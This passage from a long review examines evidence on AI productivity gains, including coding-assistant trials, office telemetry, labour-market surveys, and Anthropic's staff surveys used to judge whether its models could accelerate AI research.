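| Unnamed manufacturer | Sept–Oct 2023 | 3,054 | 0.73 | +54% | −30% to +138% |

Only the Microsoft result is statistically significant, and barely so. Accenture started another trial but abandoned it after layoffs that affected 42% of participants. The remaining data suggest a 39% fall in pull requests, with very large uncertainty, and including them lowers the combined gain from 26% to 21%.

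Microsoft's eight-month trial was also much shorter in practice, because the two groups differed substantially in their use of Copilot for only about two months. The company emailed the chosen half of its developers in September 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and two weeks later only 8.5% had signed up. Two reminders in February raised that to 42.5%. By April, the control group had heard about such tools and wanted access too, so Microsoft ended the trial early.

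As in *Dear Diary*, incomplete uptake shrinks the measured effect. With 8.5% uptake, a 26% gain among users becomes an average gain of 2.2%, which no trial of this size could have detected. With 42.5% uptake, the average gain is 11%.

To estimate the effect on users, the researchers essentially divide the difference in output between the two groups by the difference in uptake. Suppose the group with access completes 10% more tasks and its uptake is 40 percentage points higher. The estimated gain for people who used the tool because they were offered it is then 10% ÷ 0.40, or 25%. The analysis also gives more weight to weeks when the gap in uptake was large, such as those in March 2023. Most users had got Copilot only a few weeks earlier, so the Microsoft figure mainly describes beginners.

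The trials can't establish whether the gain grew with practice. The effect seemed to increase over time in a simple comparison of developers who had adopted Copilot with those who hadn't, but the randomised comparison was too imprecise to confirm this.

That simpler comparison is a form of difference-in-differences, like the one in the customer-support study, and its estimates differed greatly from the experiment's. It estimated gains of 8% at Microsoft, 53% at Accenture and 2% at the manufacturer. The experimental estimates are so uncertain that much of the disagreement could be due to chance. But the differences go in both directions, which is a reason to be cautious about any study that compares people who chose a tool with people who didn't.

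### What a pull request leaves out

A pull request can be a one-line fix or a whole new feature. The researchers argue that its typical size stays fairly stable within a company because teams have conventions about what to put in one. But an assistant could still lead people to split their work into more pull requests. Randomly assigning the tool does not prevent this problem, because only people with the tool would change their habits. METR avoided it by defining tasks in advance.

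Other records can't settle whether developers did more work or split the same work into smaller pull requests. The number of commits, the smaller saved changes that make up a pull request, rose by 14%, with an interval from −6% to 33%. That range is compatible with 26% more work and also with no increase.

Counting pull requests also leaves out the time colleagues spend reviewing them. *Vibe Coding* cites records from software teams in which the time spent on code review rose by 441%. If one developer submits more code and another has to spend more time checking it, the first developer's pull request count overstates the team's gain.

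The evidence on quality was mixed. At Microsoft, reviewers' approval rate rose by about 10%. At Accenture, developers tried to turn their code into a working program, known as a build, nearly twice as often, but the success rate of those builds fell by 17%. They may have been accepting the AI's suggestions and then running builds to test them. That can be sensible, but it makes the number of builds a poor measure of output. None of these measures shows how hard the code was to change a few months later.

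### Open-source projects that took up Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) looked for those later problems in 806 open-source projects that adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Cursor is the code editor that most developers in METR's first trial used. At the start of this period it could edit several files on request, and it later gained an agent that could also run commands and fix its own errors. Users could choose between models from several companies.

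The researchers identified adopters by a file of instructions for Cursor that some teams store with their code, and treated the file's date as the date of adoption. Most of the projects were small, and half had three contributors or fewer.

Nobody had assigned Cursor by chance, so He and colleagues built a comparison group:

1. They estimated every project's chance of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age and its past activity, with separate figures for each of the previous six months. Two equally busy projects would get different estimates if one was growing and the other shrinking.
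2. For each adopter, they picked three projects with similar estimates and the same main programming language that had not adopted Cursor. Some projects served as a match for several adopters, which left 1,380 in the comparison group.
3. Using only data from projects and months without Cursor, they predicted what each adopter would have produced without it, and subtracted that from what it actually produced.

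The match between the Cursor projects and the comparison projects was far from perfect. At adoption, the Cursor projects had four times as many pull requests on average (1,076 against 266) and were about six months younger. The prediction in step 3 accounts for lasting differences between projects, but it would be wrong if the adopters had been about to speed up even without Cursor.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted and made 55% more commits. In the second month, the increase in commits fell to about 15%. After that, He and colleagues found no significant gain in lines added or commits.

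An average over the whole period hides this. Lines added rose by an average of 29% across all the months after adoption, but one exceptional month could produce almost all of that increase without any lasting improvement. The data cover about 5.6 months per project after adoption. Suppose a project adds four times the predicted number of lines in the first month and exactly the predicted number from then on. Because the study averages logarithms, the average multiple is 4^(1/5.6), or about 1.28, which is a 28% increase.

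The problems in the code lasted longer than the burst of output. The researchers scanned every project with SonarQube, a program that flags likely faults and scores how hard code is to follow. Total warnings rose by 30% and the complexity score by 42%, and both stayed high after output returned to normal. Many of the new warnings concerned tidiness. In a sample of the projects, warnings about naming rose from 12 a month to 33, while security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8.

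The evidence for these costs is weaker than for the burst. He and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other statistical methods, and all three showed the same pattern in output. With one method, however, the changes in quality were not significant (warnings fell 10% and complexity fell 4%). That method has less statistical power because it analyses each month's adopters separately, so it may have missed a real increase in warnings or complexity. The researchers advise caution about the quality results.

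### Why the output fell back

The title *Speed at the Cost of Quality* suggests that messy code slowed the projects down. He and colleagues do find that projects add less code after their complexity rises. But by their own estimates, complexity would have to rise by more than 300% to cancel out Cursor's effect on output, and it rose by 42%. Using their published coefficient of −0.718, an increase of that size multiplies the next month's output by:

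1.42^(−0.718) = 0.78

A 22% reduction is a serious cost, but far too small to cancel a threefold gain.

It seems more likely that many people stopped using Cursor. The instruction file shows only that somebody set the tool up, and a volunteer who gets frustrated can go back to working without it. Output remained higher in months when developers were still editing their Cursor instructions. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people probably edit those instructions mostly when they are working hard on the project anyway.

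The first month's results may also overstate Cursor's effect. People often set up a new tool just as they begin a big piece of work, and they would have written some of that code without the tool. He and colleagues partly tested this by looking only at months with at least ten commits, and found that the pattern was weaker but still present.

*Vibe Coding* raises another possibility, that AI gives real gains on new code but little gain or a loss on mature code. The review presents this as a conjecture that no study has been designed to test. If it is right, the gain would shrink as a project matured, even if the tool never wrote bad code.

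These explanations lead to different decisions. If messy code caused the decline, a team should spend more time reviewing and tidying it. If people gave up on the tool, the team should find out why. And if the first month was just a busy month, the tool never produced much of a gain.

The contrast with customer support has a lot to do with the nature of the work. Programmers build on the code they wrote last month, so any messy code they left is still there, whereas a support chat ends and the next customer brings a new problem. Support workers also kept access to an assistant that their employer had built into the job, and they followed its suggestions more over time.

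### Handing the code to somebody else

Scanning code for warnings measures only indirectly how hard the code is to maintain. Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) tested this directly in *Echoes of AI* by having other people change the code. Their experiment ran in late 2024 with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. It covered assistants that complete code or answer questions in a chat, and largely predates coding agents.

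Some participants added a feature to a Java web application, with or without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each finished version to a new participant, who had to extend it without AI. If AI had produced confusing code, the participants who extended it should have taken longer or done worse work.

The experiment found no significant difference in completion time or code quality between developers who took over code written with AI and those who took over code written without it. The developers who first wrote the code had been about 31% faster with AI, by the median, although the researchers treat that comparison as observational.

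This result can be reconciled with the Cursor study by He and colleagues, because the two studies measured different things. Borg and colleagues compared code that did the same job. The Cursor study measured whole projects, which grew faster after adopting Cursor, and a larger codebase has more warnings even if each line is as good as before. In a separate analysis that allowed for this growth, the effect on warnings was no longer significant, so most of the extra warnings may come from having more code. The increase in complexity fell to about 9%.

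The experiment also had only one handover, so it can't rule out problems that build up over many. A new developer can cope with one slightly awkward feature in a small application, but might struggle with the fiftieth, particularly if nobody on the team wrote or fully read the previous forty-nine. Borg and colleagues say future work should look at this kind of bloat, and at developers losing their understanding of the code as they leave more of the thinking to assistants.

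### More code, few more releases

Coding agents have improved a great deal since those projects adopted Cursor. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code, and compared three generations of tools: the 2022 autocomplete version of GitHub Copilot; 2025 agents, such as Claude Code, that work alongside the developer; and agents, such as OpenAI's Codex, that carry out a whole task unattended.

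The researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because by 2025 so many people were using AI privately that a comparison group from the same year would have included many hidden users. They also required the matched developer to have submitted a pull request on the corresponding date, which reduces the risk of mistaking a busy spell for an effect of the tool. When they applied the same method to two coding products without AI, they found only very small effects, which suggests that the method doesn't produce large effects by itself.

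The table gives developers' output after adopting all three generations of tool, as a multiple of what they would have produced without them.

| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

A release is a numbered version of a program that the developer publishes for others to use, so it is the closest of these measures to finished work. The same tools can appear to multiply output by 17 or raise it by 30%, depending on what the researchers count.

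The multiples are averages of each developer's percentage change, so they can be much larger than the change in total output, as when percentages are averaged across tasks. The effects were larger for less active developers, so total commits probably grew less than the table suggests.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to bottlenecks, since people still have to review the code, decide what belongs in the product and prepare the release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well extra code can stand in for that human work, is 0.25. That is low, as a value of 0 would mean that code can't replace any of the work.

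For a simple example, give code and human work equal weight and set both to 1 at the start. With an elasticity of 0.25, the standard formula is:

output = (½ × code^(−3) + ½ × human work^(−3))^(−1/3)

If AI doubles the amount of code and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26%. Any further increase would require speeding up the human work or giving some of it to AI.

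The study covers only public projects, and it can estimate the effect on releases only for the minority of developers who were already making them. It does not directly measure code quality. The effects over time followed the launches of new models, so an increase may be due more to better tools than to growing skill.

Unlike the other software studies, it also checks whether anyone used the resulting software. Since mid-2025, the number of new apps has risen in several of the largest app marketplaces, including Apple's App Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four marketplaces studied. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may need longer than three months to attract users.

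## Office workers: from time saved to work done

A software company can count pull requests and a support centre can count resolved chats, but there is no agreed way to count what a human-resources manager gets done in a week. Researchers who study office workers have therefore used indirect measures, such as hours spent on email, documents finished and pay. They have found that AI tools save people time on some tasks, but it is much harder to show from any record of work that people get more done as a result.

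### Six months of email records

*Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot with 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. The trial ran for six months at most firms, starting in late 2023 or early 2024, so it tested an early version of the product. It used Microsoft's telemetry, rather than workers' estimates, to track when people opened emails, attended meetings and edited documents before and after some of them got licences. The telemetry did not record what they wrote, so the trial has no measure of quality.

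The table gives weekly averages. "Regular users" are people who used Copilot in more than half the weeks.

| Measure | Before the trial | Effect of having a licence | Effect on regular users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours in Outlook | 11.7 | −1.3 | −3.6 |
| Hours in Outlook outside working hours | 2.2 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| Hours in blocks of at least 30 minutes without email | 26.2 | +1.4 | +4.0 |
| Email conversations replied to | 13.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
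| Hours in Teams meetings | 5.2 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Hours in Word | 1.6 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| Documents completed | 0.76 | +0.03 | +0.07 |

Only the changes in the first three rows are statistically significant. Licence holders replied to about as many conversations as before, so they seem to have done the same email work in less time. The saving appeared in the first month and lasted the whole trial, which is evidence against both a long learning curve and a novelty effect.

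Licence holders' logged time on email fell by about 16 minutes a working day, compared with the 26 minutes that British civil servants reported saving across all their tasks. The logged figure depends on how "time on email" is defined. Here, an Outlook session continued until 15 minutes had passed without the person opening another email. If an employee reads six emails that take two minutes each, opening one every ten minutes produces a session of at least 52 minutes, while reading them all in a row produces one of about 12. The log would therefore record 40 minutes less email for the same reading.

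Some of the measured saving may therefore come from people checking email less often. Dillon and colleagues found that regular users had fewer sessions. An earlier report on the same experiment, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), used a narrower measure, the time people spent reading individual emails, and found that a licence saved 12 minutes a week, compared with 1.3 hours on the broader measure. The narrower figure leaves out time saved on writing, so the true saving is probably between the two. Fewer interruptions are also a benefit, even if they don't reduce the amount of email work.

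Copilot is very unlikely to have usefully reduced meeting time, which is more surprising because people used it more in Teams than in any other application. The confidence interval for licence holders runs from about half a minute less in meetings per week to ten minutes more. Dillon and colleagues suggest that people can change how they handle their own inbox, but need their colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. For half the workers, fewer than 12% of close colleagues had Copilot licences. The effects were similar for workers with more licensed colleagues, but even in that group, an average of only 37% of close colleagues had licences.

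The result for documents is less certain. In the earlier report, regular users finished Word documents 12% faster. The later analysis covered more firms, included only people who regularly used Word, and made a stricter allowance for chance. In that analysis, the saving was about 5% and not statistically significant. Documents that several people worked on were finished 25% sooner, in nine days instead of twelve, but they may have taken as many hours of work.

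Completed documents are the closest measure of output in the telemetry. The interval for licence holders runs from about 2% fewer documents to 10% more, so the trial did not find an increase but could not rule out a worthwhile one.

### The effect of a licence and the effect of using it

On average, 38% of licence holders used Copilot in a given week, ranging from 9% to 75% across firms. The average saving of 1.3 hours per licence is therefore averaged over many people who hardly used it.

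The 3.6 hours is an estimate of what regular users in particular gained. As in Microsoft's trial with programmers, Dillon and colleagues essentially divided the effect of access by the share of licence holders who became regular users. The two figures imply that this share was about 36% (1.29 ÷ 3.56).

This assumes that people who used Copilot less often saved no time. For every 100 licences, people saved about 130 hours a week in total. If only the 36 regular users benefited, they saved an average of 3.6 hours each. If 80 people used Copilot at least occasionally and all of them benefited, they saved an average of 1.6 hours each.

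In a revised version of the paper, Dillon and colleagues report a saving of two hours for the 80% of licence holders who used Copilot in the second half of the trial. Collab365 Spaces' *Study finds Copilot users spend about two fewer hours a week on email* gives the corresponding effect of having a licence as 1.4 hours. The saving for "users" fell from 3.6 hours to two, mainly because the revised version counted more people as users, while the effect of a licence barely changed. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure for users.

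### Looking for the gain in people's pay

If employees get more done, their employers may eventually pay them more. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, looked for this effect in Denmark. In late 2023 and again in late 2024, they surveyed people in 11 occupations where chatbots could plausibly help, including accountants, teachers, journalists and software developers. They linked the roughly 25,000 usable responses from each survey to official monthly records of pay and hours. They drew the sample from government registers and randomly varied the reward for taking part, to check whether reluctant people gave different answers.

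Chatbot users reported saving an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about an hour in a 37-hour week. Most used the versions of ChatGPT available in 2024.

The pay records showed no corresponding change. In the 2026 revision, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard follow people until December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release. Users whose employers encouraged chatbots earned about 9% more than similar people who didn't use them. But they had already earned 9% more before ChatGPT existed. Once the researchers compared changes over time instead of levels, the effects on pay and recorded hours were close to zero, and the confidence intervals ruled out average effects above 2%. (The 2025 version, with data to June 2024, ruled out effects above 1%.)

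Even people who reported saving more than an hour a day had no unusual pay rises. Users in occupations such as marketing, where individuals negotiate their own pay, had none either.

### What flat pay means for productivity

A gain in productivity reaches pay only if the employer shares it:

effect on pay = gain in productivity × share of the gain passed on to pay

The table shows what this would mean for two possible gains. The study could have detected effects above roughly 2%.

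| True gain in productivity | Pay effect if 5% is passed on | If 50% is passed on | If all is passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.15% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 15% | 0.75% | 7.5% | 15% |

The Danish results therefore rule out a 15% gain that employers shared equally with their staff. They are consistent with no gain, or with a 15% gain of which employers kept almost all.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard estimated that only 3% to 7% of productivity gains reached workers' pay. If so, pay is almost useless as a measure of productivity. But the estimate depends on the time savings workers reported. If they reported twice their true savings, the share would be about 6% to 14%.

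Pay can also stay flat because people accept easier work instead of a rise, or because an employer spreads the gain among all its staff, including those who don't use chatbots. A comparison of whole workplaces partly tested the second explanation, and showed no difference in total wages between those that encouraged chatbots and those that didn't. Workers' own reports matched the records, with 97.7% of users saying chatbots had not affected their earnings. This self-report is more trustworthy than an estimate of minutes saved, because people usually know whether they have had a pay rise and what reason their employer gave.

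Recorded hours have a similar limitation. A salaried employee who finishes a report early and goes for a walk will probably have the same recorded hours as before.

Comparing occupations can give a different answer. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, earnings rose in occupations highly exposed to such tools. But exposure means AI could help with the work, not that a particular person used it, and highly exposed occupations may have differed from less exposed ones in other ways.

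Employment is no better as a measure of productivity. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports that young Americans in occupations exposed to AI kept falling further behind other workers in employment through mid-2026, well after the Danish data end. Denmark had also seen a decline in early-career jobs by late 2024, but workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not account for it. Even where AI causes such a decline, firms may be hiring fewer juniors because AI already does the work or because managers expect it to soon.

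### A correlation of 0.008

The most direct way to find out whether saved time becomes output is to ask workers about both. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (Suh and Oh, 2026) reports a survey of 5,512 Korean workers that did this in May and June 2025. People who had used generative AI in the previous week reported a 3.8% reduction in working time, though about half reported little or no change. For each task, they also estimated their current volume of output relative to a level of 100 before using AI.

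The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so people who saved a lot of time were no more likely to report producing more than people who saved none. Suh and Oh conclude that workers mostly used the saved time for leisure during the working day.

Both sides of this comparison are self-reports, and random errors in either one push a correlation towards zero. In the studies that Parry and colleagues pooled, people's reports of their phone and media use had a correlation of 0.38 with the logs. Suppose reports of time saved and output are each about that accurate, with unrelated errors. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as:

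0.3 × 0.38 × 0.38 = 0.04

With about 1,800 users, chance can move the estimate by roughly 0.05 in either direction, so the survey could have missed a moderate relationship.

Some respondents may also have misunderstood the output question. About 36% of users said their output had fallen since they started using AI, a surprisingly high share given that they had used it in the past week. Some may really have been struggling with it, and inexperience was one of the reasons they gave. Others may have taken "individual output" to mean only the work they still did themselves.

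A more basic problem with interpreting the correlation is that employees who save the same amount of time per report can differ in how much they produce. Suppose AI cuts the time per report by 20% for two employees who each used to write ten reports in 40 hours. One still writes ten and finishes in 32 hours. The other still works 40 hours and writes 12.5.

The first worker has saved 20% of the time and written no extra reports, while the second has saved no time and written 25% more. Both now write 25% more reports per hour of active work. But in a group of such workers, those who saved more time would have produced less extra output. The correlation between time saved and extra output can therefore be near zero, or even negative, when AI has made everyone more productive.

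The result shows that an employer can't treat reported hours saved as a measure of extra output. If the first employee spends the eight spare hours resting at work, output per paid hour doesn't change.

The evidence that people rested is not very strong either. Suh and Oh estimate that leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points as a share of users' time at work. If people actively work for about 80% of their time at work, reducing that work by 3.8% frees about 3 percentage points, so leisure would account for less than half of the time saved.

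### A few people report most of the hours

The surveys from Denmark and Korea cover the tools of 2024 and early 2025. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more recent survey, which Northeastern University ran in the summer of 2026 with 38,375 American adults, including 20,275 workers.

Fifty-five percent of the workers did not use AI regularly. A third used it at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more. The 9% who said it saved them eight hours or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved.

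This is a problem for small pilots. Suppose the 9% save an average of 12 hours a week, another 24% save 3.5 hours, and the rest save nothing. The average is then 1.9 hours. A pilot with 50 randomly chosen staff would typically include four or five of the people who save most, but by chance it could include one or nine. If the rest of the group were typical, the average saving would be about 1.1 hours with one such person and 3 hours with nine, so the organisation could reach opposite decisions about the same tool depending on who was chosen.

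Errors may explain some of the concentration. People who report saving a whole working day every week may be greatly overestimating, and METR could not confirm any of the seven most extreme claims in its own survey. Lazer and colleagues also recruited people through an online panel, not by random sampling. They weighted the results to match the population by age, education and other characteristics, but people who join online panels may use AI more than similar people who don't.

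Employees don't necessarily get to keep the time they save. Among workers who said almost everyone at their workplace used AI, 66% said their employer had expected more work from them since it became available. Where only a few people used it, the figure was 25%. Demanding employers may also push hardest for AI, so this doesn't prove that AI raised their expectations. But where expectations have risen, employees are less likely to spend the saved time resting.

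### Where a saved hour can go

An hour saved on a task can lead to several outcomes that a questionnaire about time saved would record identically:

| Use of the hour | Effect on output per paid hour | Records that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| More of the same work | Rises | Finished cases or documents |
| Better work | Rises if quality counts as output | Blind marking, later corrections |
| Checking AI's output | None | Time logs that include review |
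| Extra tasks | Depends on whether the tasks are useful | A list of new tasks and who used the results |
| Rest | None, though the job gets easier | Records of breaks or active working time |

Asking people how they used the time they saved seems to favour respectable answers. In Denmark, where chatbot users could choose more than one answer, 85% said they spent saved time on other tasks, about 30% said they spent more time on the same tasks, and fewer than 10% mentioned extra breaks or leisure. The Korean estimate of leisure came from subtracting active working time from time at work, so people did not have to say that AI had let them rest. The two countries may really differ, but few employees want to tell an official survey that they spend saved time on breaks.

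Rest also has some value. In the Korean survey, people who saved more time reported a larger rise in job satisfaction, even if their output had not changed. In Dillon and colleagues' trial, a licence reduced time spent on email outside working hours by about 18 minutes a week, which benefits the employee without taking any paid time from the employer.

Time spent checking AI's output, however, was never really saved, and scientists seem to do a lot of checking. In *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), more than 600 scientists reported saving nearly seven hours a week on average, and mostly put the time into more research. They also reported substantial demand for ways to verify AI's output. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) describes them as losing some of the saved time to checking.

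Chat logs record part of this work. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision. The logs omit any checking done elsewhere, such as looking up a reference or repeating a calculation. But a request for revision may improve a good answer as well as repair a bad one, so the follow-ups aren't all wasted time.

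More research doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries. Scientists also told Codreanu and colleagues that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. If AI doubles the ideas a laboratory produces from two a month to four, but the laboratory can still test only two, the backlog grows by two a month and the number of tested ideas stays the same. Several of Codreanu's colleagues work for Google, and Liao and colleagues work for OpenAI. Both companies sell AI to scientists, but a growing backlog doesn't make AI look particularly good.

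In the 2025 version of the Danish study, 8.4% of workers said chatbots had also created new tasks for them. About a third of the new AI-related tasks involved checking the quality of AI output or dealing with ethics and compliance, and about a quarter involved fitting chatbots into the organisation's work.

Some of this work falls on people who save no time. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% reported that chatbots had created new work for them, mostly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of AI. A survey that asked only chatbot users about their time savings would miss this work.

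Hasan, Oettl and Samila (2025), in *From Model Design to Organizational Design*, argue that a tool that is simple for its user often creates complicated work for specialists elsewhere in the organisation. Their argument is conceptual, and they don't estimate the hours involved, but even a small support team can offset much of the time saved. If 100 employees each save an hour a week, and the organisation needs two full-time staff to maintain the system and handle compliance, those two work about 74 hours a week to save the other employees 100.

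### Gains that may arrive late

Many economists would expect the early results to be disappointing. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* that technologies with many uses pay off only after firms have invested in new skills and new ways of working. Much of this investment isn't counted as output, so measured productivity is too low while firms are investing and too high when the investment starts to pay off. On a graph, measured productivity dips and then rises, like a J.

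Take a firm with 100 employees who each produce one unit of work a year. AI immediately makes them 5% more productive, but ten of them spend the year redesigning procedures and training the others:

- measured output in the first year: 90 × 1.05 = 94.5 units, a fall of 5.5%
- measured output in the second year, if the redesign raises the gain to 20%: 100 × 1.20 = 120 units, a rise of 27% on the year before

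The first figure ignores the value of the new procedures. The second credits one year with a gain that took two years' work.

Several findings above fit this account. Copilot saved people time on email, which they could reorganise by themselves, but not in meetings, which they couldn't. Danish employers were spending staff time on training, oversight and integration. Where employers encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbot and offered training, 28% of workers used chatbots daily, compared with 7% where employers did none of these. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that their results may reflect the early part of a J-curve.

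Other evidence fits less well. The email saving appeared within a month, and so did most of the gain in customer support. Pay and employment showed no unusual changes even in Danish workplaces with all three kinds of support, or among workers who had been using chatbots since 2023. This isn't decisive, because pay and employment are poor measures of output and two years is a short time to reorganise a firm. Still, training courses and an official chatbot were not enough to produce a visible effect.

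Managers can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result from AI, because they can always say that the gains will come next year. People use the 11-week figure to excuse disappointing pilots in the same way. To make the claim testable, a manager would have to say in advance what the firm is changing, how much staff time that will take, which measure of output should rise, and by when. A firm that has bought licences and changed nothing else can't blame its flat results on the time spent reorganising.

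It would count against the theory if firms that adopted AI early and redesigned their work still produced no more per paid hour than similar firms after several years, provided the confidence interval was narrow enough to exclude a worthwhile gain. Waiting longer for a gain would then be hard to justify. It would also count against the theory if firms that only bought licences gained as much as firms that reorganised, since reorganising would then have made no difference.

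Danish data may provide some of this evidence. Humlum and Vestergaard could not compare sales per worker because the company accounts available to them ended in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared. With accounts for later years, they could compare workplaces that encouraged and invested in chatbots with those that did neither. If the J-curve is right, the first group will look no better, or slightly worse, for some years and then pull ahead.

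## Staff surveys at AI companies as evidence of faster AI research

Employers usually ask staff about time savings to decide whether to buy a tool. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has asked its staff similar questions to help judge how dangerous a new model might be. The worry is that AI could speed up AI research. Better models would then arrive sooner and speed up work on their successors, perhaps until safety testing could not keep up.

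Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy therefore requires stronger safeguards once a model reaches certain thresholds. When the company released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, one threshold was the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely for the company. For Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, that threshold was the ability either to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or to dramatically accelerate AI progress, for example by doubling its pace.

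Anthropic had hoped to rule out the entry-level threshold with fixed tasks, such as making a piece of code run faster, on which a low score would show that a model fell short. But Opus 4.5 scored 0.604 on one group of research tasks where only a score below 0.6 could rule out the threshold, and Opus 4.6 did too well on most of the tasks for them to be useful. In the system card for Opus 4.6 (the report published with a new model), Anthropic wrote that its decision "rests primarily on an internal survey of Anthropic staff".

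### Three surveys, three designs

The table shows what Anthropic published about its surveys for the three models.

| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 16, including people in general research and maintenance | 18 on replacing staff, about 130 on productivity |
| Time spent with the model | Over 2 hours of deliberate testing | Not stated | Not stated |
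| Could it replace an entry-level researcher? | None thought it had reached the threshold | At first, 2 said it already could and 3 said it probably could within three months | 1 said it already could and 4 gave it a 50% chance within three months |
| Productivity gain | Median 100%, mean 220% | Median 100%, mean 152%, range 30% to 700% | Geometric mean of about 4 times |
| Anthropic's conclusion | Below the threshold | Below the threshold | Below the threshold |

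A gain of 100% means being twice as productive, so "4 times" is a gain of 300%. A geometric mean gives less weight to very high answers than an ordinary average does (for answers of 2 and 8, the geometric mean is 4 and the ordinary average is 5). The figure of 130 respondents comes from METR, which describes a poll on Slack, a workplace chat service.

Anthropic decided to treat its survey on Opus 4.5 as ruling out the threshold if fewer than half the participants thought the model could completely automate a junior researcher and their median productivity estimate was below 3 times. The median was 2 times, but the mean was 3.2 times, above the limit Anthropic had set for the median.

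Anthropic set no limit for Opus 4.6, and the fourfold figure reported for Mythos Preview would probably have exceeded the earlier limit. The company had warned that its limits were likely to change and had good reasons to change them, but a limit that applies to only one survey is a weak constraint.

The surveys can't show a trend either, because the respondents changed. The median was the same for Opus 4.5 and 4.6, but Anthropic surveyed mostly enthusiasts about Opus 4.5 and deliberately avoided doing so for Opus 4.6. The change of sample may therefore have hidden a larger benefit from Opus 4.6. Anthropic also asked people to compare the models directly, and nobody thought the step from Opus 4.5 to 4.6 was bigger than the previous one. This comparison is probably more useful, since staff had used both models recently.

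With so few people, one answer can change the mean a lot. If only one of the 16 respondents for Opus 4.6 claimed a 700% gain, leaving that person out reduces the mean from 152% to about 115%. Small samples can also miss a group of staff. If the model could already replace entry-level researchers in areas that employed one-sixth of the staff, a random sample of 16 would include nobody from those areas about one time in twenty.

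Two hours is also a very short trial, even for people who know the earlier models well. Opus 4.6 made one piece of code run 190 times as fast when the model used Anthropic's standard software, and 427 times as fast when it used an experimental version of that software. A respondent who had used only the standard version could hardly have known what the model was capable of.

### Only the alarming answers got a second look

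Anthropic contacted the five people who said that Opus 4.6 could already replace an entry-level researcher or would probably be able to within three months. Several had given other answers inconsistent with this, such as a very low estimate of their own productivity gain. Anthropic reported that all five either had a different or easier threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection, and concluded that none of the 16 respondents believed the model met the threshold.

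METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines this survey in detail, using the questions and other material Anthropic supplied. One of the five never directly answered the question in the follow-up, so the accurate result was that 15 people thought it unlikely and one gave an unclear answer.

More seriously, the follow-up could correct mistakes in only one direction. If some of the other 11 had also misread the question and would have said "likely" on reflection, nobody would have found out. METR adds that employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, though it saw no sign of strong pressure here.

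The answer options were too coarse as well. The lowest was "unlikely", which the form defined as a chance below 50%. Someone who thought there was a 45% chance that the model could do the job within three months would have ticked the same box as someone who thought it was impossible. Fifteen such answers are therefore compatible with a very high risk.

The survey's wording may also have encouraged low answers. Its title named the safety level it was meant to rule in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". This could produce a demand effect, in which respondents give the answers they think are expected. A question about productivity may encourage high answers instead, if employees of an AI company want to speak well of its product.

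METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but not because of the survey. It relied mainly on its own tests and on the fact that the public had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating an important scientific field. That kind of evidence isn't available before release, when the company has to make its decision. (Anthropic had the right to veto publication of the review but made no redactions.)

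### What "4 times" could mean

The productivity poll for Mythos Preview had the most respondents, but its result is the hardest to interpret. Anthropic says it asked technical staff what productivity gain they got compared with having no AI help. The average answer was about 4x. Anthropic says it takes this figure seriously and that the figure fits its own experience with the model.

Anthropic needed to explain that number because its models had also begun improving faster. The pace of improvement on its index of test scores had risen to between 1.86 and 4.3 times the earlier rate, depending on where the analysts split the trend. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributed this to advances by human researchers. It also argued that staff who were 4 times as productive would less than double the pace of progress. Research also needs computing power, which doesn't increase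 when people write code faster.

In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an analyst at an AI safety research organisation points out that "4 times" could refer to several quantities:

- how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI
- how many times as many similar employees the company would need without AI
- how much faster all its employees would have to work, at everything from coding to meetings, for the company to do as well without AI

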